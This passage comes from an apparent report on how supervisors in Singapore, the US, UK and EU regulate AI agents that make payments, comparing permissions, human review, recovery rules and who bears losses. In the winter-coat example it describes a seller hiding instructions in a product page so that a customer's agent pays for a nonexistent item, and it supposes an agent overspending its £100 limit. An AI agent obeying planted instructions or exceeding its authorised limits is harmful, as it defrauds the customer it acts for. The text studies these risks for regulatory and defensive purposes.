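In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor, proposed guidelines on AI risk that explicitly cover agents. Financial firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. The draft also covers human oversight, testing, suppliers and monitoring, and would give firms a year to adapt. The reliance criterion resembles the OCC's transfer of agency, but MAS gives more weight to complexity, so a complex drafting tool could get a higher rating in Singapore than in the United States.

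MAS guidelines aren't law, but not following them can affect a firm's risk rating from MAS. This makes them closer to supervisory expectations than the OCC's framework is. MAS's older guidelines on technology risk already recommend least privilege and separation of duties, although they were written with staff in mind.

MAS also issues binding notices. One requires banks to be able to restore a critical system within four hours and to tell MAS about a serious incident within an hour of discovering it. If an agent damaged a bank's core ledger, the bank would have to meet these deadlines even if no attacker was responsible.

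### What insurance supervisors have published

Insurance supervisors' main texts cover AI in general, so an insurer has to work out for itself how they apply to an agent that can make payments.

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents state insurance regulators in the United States, adopted a model bulletin on AI in December 2023. Each state decides whether to issue it, and those that do ask insurers to have a written programme for managing AI, including in claims handling, and to check their suppliers. The bulletin creates no separate law for AI but restates that existing laws on unfair claims practices apply whatever technology insurers use. An insurer whose agent repeatedly rejected valid claims could therefore break these laws even if it followed every rule about AI.

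EIOPA, the EU's insurance supervisor, published an opinion on AI governance in August 2025. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act neither bans nor treats as high-risk. Its subjects include data, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity, all of which matter for the claims agent. EIOPA's later survey found few uses of agents, which may explain why detailed advice on payment permissions has not been a priority.

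In July 2025, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) issued a paper on applying its existing principles to AI. The paper gives supervisors advice and examples but adds no requirements. National law and an insurer's own limits matter much more than the paper when the insurer decides whether its AI agent may pay £500.

### Permissions, human review, recovery and liability compared

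The table sets out some of the main provisions in each place. Only the entries marked "binding" are legal requirements.

| Subject | United States | United Kingdom | European Union | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | OCC examiners may consider what the agent can access and do | The FCA expects firms to understand and control the agent's autonomy | DORA limits access to what approved tasks need (binding) | MAS recommends least privilege |
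| Human review | OCC examiners may consider whether it suits the consequences and reversibility | FCA consumer guidance describes case-by-case approval or preset limits | DORA has no general duty to approve each payment | The MAS draft includes human oversight |
| Recovery | Banks must report serious computer incidents within 36 hours (binding) | Banks and larger insurers must keep important services within set limits on disruption (binding) | Firms must test recovery and check restored data (binding) | Banks must be able to restore critical systems within four hours (binding) |
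| Liability | Banks must correct their own errors in consumers' electronic transfers (binding) | Payment firms must generally refund unauthorised payments (binding) | Payment firms must generally refund unauthorised payments (binding) | MAS guidelines expect banks to bear losses that they cause |

The law is firmest on recovery, probably because supervisors have had decades of computer failures to learn from. It is weakest on human review. The Financial Stability Board has suggested human approval for actions above a set value, but its guidance doesn't bind firms, and officials have doubted that people can review everything an agent does.

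An international firm could build one set of controls around the strictest of these rules. It might give each agent its own login with limited permissions to satisfy DORA and plan to recover within four hours to satisfy MAS, then use the same evidence to answer the OCC's examiners. It would still have to handle liability country by country, because national law determines who bears a loss.

### Who pays for an agent's mistaken payment

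When an insurer's own agent pays a false £450 claim, the insurer loses its own money. It can try to recover the money from the claimant, or from the model's supplier if their contract allows. Whatever that contract says, the insurer remains responsible for its duties to its supervisor and customers. If the agent rejects a valid claim, the insurer still owes the money under the policy.

If a bank's own agent sends a customer's money without the customer's instruction, the payment is unauthorised, and in Britain the bank will normally have to refund it. The cause of the error matters in any dispute between the bank and its supplier, but the customer shouldn't have to wait for that dispute to be settled.

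Payments by a customer's own agent are much harder to classify. Pinsent Masons' *What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like* considers an agent whose customer has approved a budget of £100 a month but not any particular purchase. The law firm suggests that regulators might first ask what the customer authorised the agent to do, and then whether each payment stayed within those limits. The company that deployed the agent might have to take some responsibility for whether payments stay within the limits.

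Suppose the customer tells the agent to buy a winter coat for up to £100. If the agent spends £130, it has clearly exceeded its authority. If it spends £90 on a coat in the wrong size, the payment is within the limit, and the customer probably has to rely on the shop's returns policy. The hardest case is when the agent pays £90 for a coat that doesn't exist, to a seller who hid instructions in the product page. The customer is then a victim of fraud, even though the payment is within the limit.

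British payment firms must reimburse many customers whom fraudsters trick into sending money. In the coat example, however, the fraudster tricked the agent. Pinsent Masons expects the reimbursement rules will need to cover such cases and settle when the agent's developer should pay. In its view, it is currently unclear how liability is divided among the customer, the developer, the payment firm and the seller.

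British rules generally require payers to confirm their identity with two independent proofs, drawn from something they know, something they have and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, so Pinsent Masons suggests that the customer give it a token for a limited time and purpose. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that if the person in charge of a firm's payment services is responsible for agents' payments, they need enough control over the system, which is hard to achieve when an agent chooses its own steps. Hard limits on the payment tool would give that person some control without requiring them to approve every step.

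Making the bank refund the customer first and then pursue the developer would be simplest for customers, but it would give banks a strong reason to block outside agents, as several American banks have done. Making customers bear the loss would encourage them to set low budgets, although they have no practical way to test whether an agent can resist hidden instructions. The developer can test for this weakness and fix it, which is a good reason to make the developer bear losses from known flaws. However, proving that a flaw was known could take more time than a £90 dispute justifies.

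### Flexible guidance or firm rules

UK Finance (2025), the trade body for British banks, argues against introducing rules too early. It wants expectations for agents to be proportionate and to address specific points of real uncertainty, so that useful products aren't delayed. Its members would bear the cost of new rules, but the argument has some merit. A 2025 rule requiring a person to approve every agent action might have made agents wait for permission to read policy documents, while doing little to improve the review of their payments.

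Guidance also suits a fast-changing technology because it is far easier to update than a law. The OCC expects to update its framework regularly. FCA chief executive Nikhil Rathi has acknowledged that traditional rule-making alone can't keep pace with the technology, according to Pinsent Masons. The best ways to test an agent or detect hidden text may be different in a year, and a firm shouldn't have to keep using an outdated detector because the law names it.

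Optional guidance has less influence on a firm that would prefer to save money. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* asks whether a bank could immediately name the individual accountable for each agent in its critical processes. Under the April guidance, a bank doesn't break a rule just by being unable to answer. The Bank of England's Sarah Breeden has said that existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". The FCA and the Treasury are reviewing whether British payment rules need to change for agents, as Linklaters' *UK payments priorities for 2026 include agentic AI and stablecoins* explains.

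The case for binding rules is strongest where a firm's choices harm others. For example, a company has little reason to slow its own agent's withdrawals just to help prevent a run on its bank. Liability also needs binding rules, because a customer, a bank and a developer can't settle it among themselves if no contract covers all three.

Supervisors can set binding rules without prescribing a technology. The SEC's market access rule, for instance, applies to orders regardless of which software produced them. A similar rule for agents could require a payment limit that the model can't change, and let each firm choose the amount and the software. Such a rule also needs active supervision, because Knight Capital's losses occurred while the market access rule was in force. Supervisors would therefore need to see a test in which the limit blocks a payment, not just a document stating that the limit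 exists.
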